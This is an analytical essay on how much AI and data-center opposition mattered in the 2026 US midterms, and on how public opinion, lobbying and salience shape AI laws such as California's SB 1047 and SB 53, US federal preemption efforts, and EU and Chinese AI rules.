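| Siewert, exit poll | A crucial factor | About 25% |
| Mills, Cygnal's post-election poll | What drove their vote | 1% |
| Cato Institute, on the Times and Siena poll | Most important issue | Under 1% |

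These figures could all be accurate without showing how many votes AI changed. In a hypothetical race, 100 voters choose between a Republican who welcomes data centers and a Democrat who opposes them. Asked for their main reason, 99 name the cost of living, democracy or some other issue, and one names AI. But 55 of the 100 also call AI a major factor. Most of those 55 would vote the same way whatever the candidates thought of AI, including the one who named it as the main reason, a lifelong Democrat. The other four are torn. Without AI, they would split evenly and the race would be tied at 50 votes each. With it, all four choose the Democrat, so AI changes two votes and the Democrat wins by 52 to 48.

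There could just as easily have been no torn voters. Most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a new data center in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For them, at least, their opposition was usually too weak to outweigh party loyalty and other concerns.

The best direct evidence that data centers affected the vote is an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Among people who opposed local data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This is consistent with data centers winning votes for Democrats, but people who had already turned against Trump may also have turned against data centers because he promoted them.

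There was also limited room for AI to change people's minds. J.L. Partners estimates that the national vote swung 15 points towards the Democrats between 2024 and 2026, with 10 points coming from differences in turnout and five from voters who switched sides. Those who switched also had inflation, corruption and a war with Iran to consider. AI could also have affected turnout, perhaps by giving rural Trump voters a reason to stay home. But small towns and rural areas moved 16 points towards the Democrats, compared with 25 points in cities, according to KIOS's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups* (2026). If anger about data centers in the countryside had been a main cause, one might have expected a larger rural swing.

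Voters can want action on AI even if it is not among their main concerns. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, AI companies and data centers ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies. A new Congress could therefore find that restricting AI is popular, but that few people will vote it out for failing to do so.

### The defeated Republicans

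Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argues that supporters of AI were the most likely to lose. The magazine rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), based on their votes and public statements about AI. By the day after the election, 15 House Republicans had lost their seats, 13 of whom Newsweek had classed as boosters.

Little can be concluded from this without knowing the share of boosters among the Republicans who survived. Suppose views on AI made no difference. If 87% of all House Republicans were boosters, one would expect about 13 out of 15. If 70% were, chance would still produce 13 or more about one time in eight. Newsweek does not give the share, although it reports that Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97.

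The scores therefore partly measure party, and Democrats won widely that year. A better test would compare Republican boosters and sceptics in equally competitive districts. It would also use the final results, since some races were still undecided when Newsweek published its count.

### What AI money bought

Two rival networks of super PACs tried to influence who would write AI law. Super PACs are political committees that can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats,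 as Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

Leading the Future and Public First had their most expensive fight in June, in a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

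Both networks could point to other primary wins. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) lists Valerie Foushee, a Democrat who beat a progressive challenger with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First committee, and Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom Leading the Future supported with over $300,000. Spending is more promising in a primary than in a general election, since few people vote and they can't simply follow their party. But Foushee and Moskowitz were sitting members of Congress, who usually win their primaries anyway.

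In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, where a victory doesn't show whether the spending had any effect. The one large exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to the group spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

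Public First's co-leader Brad Carson took Graham's defeat as proof that "being pro-data center can't help you". But the money arrived in the final weeks, when she already seemed to be in trouble, so her loss is no surprise. Stan also reports that most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever AI network supported them, so having allies who wanted stricter AI rules evidently did not protect them much either.

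Total donations by AI investors are a poor measure of what they spent on AI policy. Miller and colleagues put Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans' at $50 million, far more than Leading the Future spent on candidates. On the other side, Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, according to Newsweek. This spending is better evidence that strategists thought the issue would move voters than that it actually did.

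### Opposing a building or opposing AI

Many people who voted against data centers may not have opposed AI. Grove City, Ohio, approved an amendment that mentions data centers only once, as an example of heavy industry. According to WVXU's *From Trenton to Grove City, data centers are on Ohio ballots* (2026), the amendment covers any development that occupies at least 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of power or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. That could include a car factory. In Upper Sandusky, nearly 77% voted for a ban. Angela Huffman, who helped organize the campaign there, told reporters that she does not oppose AI in general.

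People's stated reasons also suggest that AI is often secondary. When people in the August survey explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. In a February poll by Cygnal (2026), just 22% associated data centers mainly with enabling AI, while 20% associated them mainly with storing data.

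Yet the exit poll found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who expect it to help society were more open to them. Jim Henson, who ran the Texas poll, noticed that many people with opinions about data centers do not live near one. He thinks the issue has become a "lightning rod" for unease about AI and dislike of large companies. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Hearing that the buildings also run GPS and Netflix did little to change their minds.

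Trenton's vote went against data centers despite the promise of tax relief and school money, which suggests that residents object to more than paying for somebody else's computers. However, neither benefit would have reduced noise or water use. Researchers could separate the motives better with a survey experiment that describes the same building to three groups, as an AI data center, a bank's data center or a refrigerated warehouse, with the same noise, water use and effect on bills. Any difference in opposition would come from what people think the building is for.

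None of the descriptions of the ballot measures mention testing, monitoring or shutting down AI systems, so the 40 victories out of 41 are little evidence of how people would vote on alignment measures like these.

### What one election can show about salience

An issue's salience in an election depends partly on what people are voting on. In votes on whether to allow data centers, people did not have to weigh the issue against inflation or Trump, and even many Republicans seem to have voted against data centers. In congressional races, opinions about data centers competed with every other issue. Votes on other ballot measures also diverged from the party results that day. *From data centers to abortion* (Martínez and Javaid, 2026) reports that Ohio and North Carolina passed stricter voter identification laws and Idaho kept its abortion ban, despite the Democrats' national success.

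This also happens outside the United States. Austrians rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear plant in a 1978 referendum, and six months later gave Bruno Kreisky, the chancellor who had campaigned for the plant, the largest majority of his career. But in many countries, citizens can rarely put a local question on the ballot. Opponents of data centers there would have to work through parties, planning officials or courts, and their opposition might be much less visible in election results.

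The 2026 election was also unusually hard for a new issue to influence, because consumer prices had risen 3.7% in a year and 79% of voters said inflation had caused their families hardship. If inflation were less of a concern, the share of voters who name AI as their top issue could grow from 1% even if opinions of AI didn't worsen. It could also grow after large layoffs or a serious accident, but one election can't show how quickly.

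Ohio may provide a better test, because Conserve Ohio's constitutional amendment would put large data centers to a vote across the whole state, including places where nobody plans to build one. The group hopes to hold that vote in 2027, but it had only about 150,000 signatures by mid-November. It will probably need more than 459,000 valid ones, because the threshold is a tenth of the votes cast for governor, and turnout in 2026 was the highest since 1990.

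## When public opinion changes AI law

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, but few vote based on the issue. Political scientists have long studied whether governments respond to such opinions, and the answer depends heavily on how closely the public follows the issue.

### Whether governments follow the public

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy between 1935 and 1979. The two often moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. Page and Shapiro also concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion.

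Most later scholars agree that salience matters. But the sociologist Burstein argues that researchers have mainly studied salient issues, and that a representative sample of policies would give a more accurate picture. Pollsters rarely ask about obscure rules, so nobody knows whether the public gets its way on them. Many alignment measures depend on such rules. A poll can show that people want AI companies to test their models, but pollsters don't ask how many days a company should have to report a failed test.

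In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a much bleaker conclusion. They examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked which ones the government adopted within four years. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and organised interest groups, the views of average citizens seemed to make almost no difference.

The result is hard to interpret because rich and average Americans mostly want the same things. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, points out that Gilens and Page made a claim about who causes policy and did not show that average Americans usually lose. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of 1,779 policies. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and average Americans 87 times, a gap that could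 easily be due to chance. Policies that only the rich wanted passed 37% of the time, and policies that only average Americans wanted passed 26% of the time. Both groups usually failed to get changes that only they wanted, which helps anyone who opposes a new AI law.

Gilens had also run an analysis of only those policies on which the support of rich and poor differed by more than 10 points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this can hide the influence of poorer people. Some invented figures show how:

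| Who likes the policy more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Within the top two rows, and within the bottom two, policies with 20 points more support among the poor have a 10-point higher chance of passing. But across all four rows, policies with 30%, 50% and 70% support among the poor have the same average chance of passing, 35%, as if poor people's views were irrelevant. These figures would result if legislators followed only the affluent, or if they followed the poor while something else, such as lobbying, helped the policies that the affluent prefer.

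Enns therefore treated the public as one group, compared its influence with that of interest groups, and found that policy followed both. On the statistical model's scale, the estimated effect was 3.11 for public opinion, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for groups with a mass membership, though the difference between the first two could be due to chance. The data can't show how much influence billionaires have, because the "affluent" in these studies are families around the 90th income percentile, who earned about $155,000 in 2022 and are far less wealthy than the investors who fund AI super PACs.

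Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, argues that business loses influence over an issue as the public comes to care about it. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the book containing that chapter, studies the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers got the rules they wanted mainly because they lobbied well and legislators deferred to their expertise, and less because of campaign donations. If AI policy works the same way, companies will have less say over data centers, which voters follow closely, than over who designs a safety test and what counts as failing it.

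### Demand as a thermostat

Pollsters often ask whether the government is doing enough about AI. The answers depend both on what people want and on what they think the government already does. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, expresses this as

$$R = P^* - P$$

where $P^*$ is the level of policy people prefer, $P$ is the current level and $R$ is their demand for more.

Suppose that people want AI rules with a strictness of 70 out of 100, and the current rules have a strictness of 30. Demand for more regulation is the difference, 40. If a new law raises strictness to 50, demand falls to 20, even though no one has changed their mind. A pollster who asked only whether people wanted more regulation might wrongly report that the public had turned against regulation.

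Preferences can also change. If more capable models lead people to want a strictness of 90, demand returns to 40 even though the new law is still in force.

Wlezien tested the idea on American federal spending on defence and five social programmes, using surveys from 1973 to 1991. For each, he measured demand for more spending as the share of people who thought the government spent too little minus the share who thought it spent too much. Demand fell when Congress approved more money and rose when it approved less.

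Wlezien expected this only where policy is clear and salient. A budget is a single number, and the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left* describes research showing that news coverage gives people a good idea of whether spending is rising or falling. An AI law can be harder to follow because it may consist of 20 pages on incident reports. If only a quarter of people notice the law in the example, people on average think strictness has risen from 30 to 35, and demand falls only to 35.

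A law can also seem stricter than it is, which makes public demand for stricter rules fall too early. If people believe that strictness has reached 60 when poor enforcement keeps it at 35, their demand will be 10 rather than the 35 it would be if they knew the truth.

Nobody seems to have tested this model on AI. In the Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, three-quarters of Americans thought the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI or be open about it. That means demand was above zero for most people, but the poll doesn't show how far above, or how many would vote on the issue.

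### Short attention and late evidence

Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, experts worry about a problem that the public has hardly noticed. Dramatic events then cause alarm and enthusiasm for solving it. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, their interest declines, and the problem finally enters a long period of occasional attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* tested this on American government, and Hogwood (1985) reports that organisational activity peaked at the same time as public concern or just after it. Supporters of a testing law would therefore benefit from having a draft ready before a warning incident, since they may have little time afterwards.

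AI fits the cycle only partly. Concern rose sharply in 2023, but in Pew's surveys it has not fallen since. New models and new incidents may keep restarting the cycle. Attention may also have risen and fallen while concern stayed high, which Pew's surveys would not show because they do not measure how often people think about AI.

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a dilemma about timing. Early on, a government can easily change a technology but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology and resist changes to it. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes this dilemma worse because it develops quickly, is hard to inspect and spreads across many sectors. Chesterman (2023) sees the real question as when to regulate emerging technologies, rather than whether to.

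Gradual diffusion also makes the timing of AI laws a political problem. In 2020, few people would have objected to a law on AI companions, but few wanted one. By 2030, many people may want such a law, but millions may also have companions they would miss.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of experience and finds the dilemma real but not absolute. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant, and in civil aviation, where competent organisations run standardised systems with several layers of protection. They struggled with technologies whose capabilities are broad and poorly defined, and with risks that depend on how people respond. AI belongs partly in both groups. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so inspectors would know where to go, but nobody can list everything people will do with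 those models. The review also finds that supporters of regulation often lose the first round or two and win later, as evidence accumulates and compliance becomes cheaper.

### California's two safety bills

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train, followed that course. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, accept liability for certain harms and be able to turn off models under their control.

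Polls on the bill gave very different results, mostly because they gave respondents different information about it. The American Prospect obtained the wording of a poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, and compared it with one by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation. In September AIPI wrote a third poll with Dean Ball, a critic of AI regulation.

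| Who wrote the poll | What it told people | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Commerce | Small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars, and companies might leave | 28% |
| AIPI | Companies would have to run safety tests and could be liable for catastrophic harm | 70% |
| AIPI and Ball | The bill's requirements, with arguments from both sides | 62% |

The joint poll is the most trustworthy of the three. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% support and 25% opposition. When the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, the supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 15.

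Many people had hardly formed an opinion of the bill. In AIPI's July poll, *SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024), 47% wanted their state legislators to vote for it, 15% wanted them to vote against it and 38% were unsure. AIPI itself described AI as less salient than other political topics. These figures would have given a governor little reason to expect voters to punish a veto.

The bill passed the State Assembly by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Its opponents then focused on Governor Gavin Newsom. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator hired lobbyists with ties to him, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged him to veto the bill. OpenAI also urged a veto, while more than a hundred Hollywood stars asked him to sign, Fortune (2024) reported.

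Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest models, regardless of whether anyone used them for risky purposes, and could give the public "a false sense of security". In terms of the thermostat, he feared the law would seem stricter than it was. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on more evidence about a technology "still in its infancy", which is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. The message doesn't show whether this was his real reason or lobbying persuaded him.

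After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on the most capable models. Senator Scott Wiener's office said his next bill, SB 53, would turn AI companies' existing voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The largest developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. The law does not require them to be able to shut their models down.

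Public opinion can't explain why one bill failed and the other passed, since most Californians already supported the first. SB 53 required less, the experts had given Newsom some political cover, and Anthropic endorsed it. The public's support may have encouraged Wiener to try again, but companies probably had more influence over the law's content.

### Washington

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. The technology industry had lobbied for it, while state attorneys general, Republican governors, child safety groups and musicians had lobbied against it. The public was more divided than the Senate. In AIPI's joint poll, 47% of Californians wanted their state to lead on AI if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted to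 leave the matter to the federal government. Few voters can have followed the provision closely, because it was one item in an enormous bill. The organised groups that opposed it seem to have defeated the industry, with public opinion playing a smaller part.

An attempt to put a similar rule into the annual defence bill also failed later in 2025. That December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considered too burdensome, as Newsmax reported. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order relied mainly on lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal money. It went against the majority who thought the government was doing too little, but a president risks few votes by defying them because they vote on other issues.

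A ban on superintelligence has had popular support but little success. In an autumn 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should until it is provably safe. That is compatible with CBS's finding that very few wanted to stop AI completely, because people can want to keep today's chatbots without wanting anything much more powerful. In September 2026, when Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It has not become law. By November, according to the magazine Reason, Casar's priority was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Wiener had also followed his earlier bill with a smaller one.

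President Trump's statements about AI changed several times that autumn. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as the United States did not fall far behind China. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

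Trump does not seem to have been just following the polls. Navigator Research found that Americans' views of AI improved between September and October, as he was becoming more open to guardrails. AI agents had recently broken into company and government websites, an election was approaching, and he was negotiating with China, so there are too many possible causes to pick one. AI investors had also given his party a great deal of money. A task force suited the circumstances because it let him show concern without needing a vote in Congress or imposing anything on companies. It also fits the finding that governments reorganise when public concern peaks.

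### Local officials

Officials may also change their minds for the same reasons as voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties halved.

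This happened over the same months as the jump in public concern. Politicians and voters had both just seen ChatGPT arrive and read the same alarming news, so the timing doesn't show that politicians were following voters. Studies that match opinion with policy can wrongly credit public opinion for a policy change when a single event moved both.

Only 30% of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52% did not. Most (57%) thought it unlikely that they would have to make such decisions in the next few years, but three years later many places were voting on data centers.

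Their support was also broad rather than specific. 72% thought rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair would benefit the country, slightly fewer than the 76% who favoured retraining for workers. Officials who lack confidence on the subject may depend on whoever offers them a draft law, and companies can usually afford to write one.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act began with officials, not public alarm. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before most Europeans had used a chatbot. In the German survey of June 2023, nearly everyone wanted legal requirements for AI, but most had not heard of the proposed rules, so the issue had wide support but low salience. That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, which European AI companies had lobbied against. The rules survived in a milder form that requires developers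 of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

Companies kept lobbying after the law had passed and journalists had turned to other topics. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by more than a year. This is roughly what Culpepper would predict, because a technical delay attracts less attention than a vote on whether to regulate AI at all.

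China has no competitive national elections, but it has regulated AI quickly. Chesterman notes that many observers were cynical about its lack of regulation, yet laws it adopted in 2021 and 2022 contained principles close to European ones. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality, which would require companies to watch for emotional dependence and intervene. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment found no clear preference for safety over innovation among Chinese respondents, so public demand does not obviously explain China's regulation. Enns points out that even authoritarian governments take public opinion into account, but outsiders can rarely see how.

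In the democracies, most people wanted regulation whether or not it passed. Outcomes depended more on how much a measure demanded, whether one person or chamber could block it, and whether organised groups as well as survey respondents supported it.

### Trust and the demand for testing

Trust could weaken support for alignment measures. Bullock and colleagues provide some evidence for this: they found that people who trust AI companies or AI systems are less willing to slow AI down. But that is a correlation, and it concerns slowing AI rather than alignment measures such as testing.

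Support for regulation may also depend on whom people trust. Zhang and Dafoe cite research suggesting that people favour government regulation if they trust the government more than large companies. In their own 2018 survey, 41% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI, compared with 26% for the federal government. Yet 82% thought that AI and robots needed careful management, so people can want AI supervised without trusting those who might do it.

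Successful testing could also weaken public support for testing. If tests catch nearly every fault before release, users see a product that works and may wonder why companies spend months testing it. They may also trust the model on the wrong evidence, because it could behave well in millions of ordinary conversations and still be dangerous in rare situations that only testers create. This effect is plausible, but nobody has shown that it has reduced support for an AI law.

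### Attachment and the cost of withdrawal

There is better evidence that attached users can make it hard to withdraw a model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, protests helped bring it back within days. However, OpenAI wanted to keep its customers, and no safety order required the withdrawal.

TikTok's history in the United States suggests that a law against a popular AI product might be easier to pass than to enforce. In April 2024 the United States passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. In Pew's surveys, public support for a ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 32% by summer 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and the app went offline for less than a day. Trump then repeatedly put off enforcement for about a year, until a deal moved the American business to new owners. TikTok's users may have been more attached to its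 videos and to one another than to its software, but AI regulators could face a similar problem.

Retraining a model could be harder to defend than withdrawing it, because users can compare the new version with the one they remember, and a safer chatbot might also be colder. Advance notice might reduce users' resistance, but a dangerous model would stay in use during the notice period. A sensible law might therefore require notice for routine retirements and allow immediate shutdown in an emergency.

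So far, legislators have treated people's attachment to chatbots more as a danger than as an interest to protect. A California law from October 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who mention suicide, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine.

### Moral regard and laws against personhood

If many people came to believe that AI systems have interests, they might object to some of the methods that keep those systems safe. Testers deceive models, put them in distressing scenarios and try to make them misbehave. Companies retrain models to change what they appear to want, and delete failed versions. Someone who thinks a model can suffer has reason to want limits on all these practices.

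Surveys show that a minority of people already think AI is sentient, but there is no clear case of a legislature weakening a safety measure for an AI's sake. The idea that this could happen still rests almost entirely on argument.

Several American states have instead denied AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 by excluding AI from its legal definition of a person, and Utah in 2024. These laws also cover animals or parts of nature such as rivers, so they were partly a response to campaigns for the rights of nature. That makes them weak evidence that voters had strong views about chatbots. Legislators faced little resistance, since few people want AI systems to have citizenship or a vote.

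Denying AI legal personhood helps safety in one way, because a company can't avoid liability by claiming that its AI is a separate legal person. But a state can deny personhood and still adopt welfare rules. Many countries restrict experiments on animals, which are not legal persons either. A state could likewise require researchers to justify an AI test that might cause suffering. Such a rule need not make AI less safe, provided that it allowed necessary tests and emergency shutdowns.

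### Opposition and what it wins

Local opponents of data centers can win bans, as they did in November 2026, but a ban may only move the data center elsewhere and does not make models safer. If enough places banned data centers, a shortage of computing power might slow development and give researchers more time, but no study shows that local bans have had this effect.

Bans might even reduce demand for better rules. In the thermostat example, suppose a state passes a moratorium on data centers, and voters see it as raising the strictness of AI regulation from 30 to 50. Their demand for further rules would fall from 40 to 20, even though nobody has tested any models. This would happen only if people think of AI regulation as one thing. If they see data centers and model testing as separate issues, the moratorium would leave demand for testing at 40. Researchers could check this with a survey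 experiment that tells half the sample about a local ban before asking everyone about testing.

Public opposition could also make technical safeguards more likely. A company that fears a moratorium has more reason to accept testing, and legislators who want to respond to angry voters need a bill they can support. SB 53 is weak evidence for this, since companies had less reason to fight it than a stricter bill. But the compromise works only if opponents want it. People who object to noise, electricity bills or AI itself may see a testing law as permission to keep building, and a legislator who offers them one could lose their support without gaining anyone else's.
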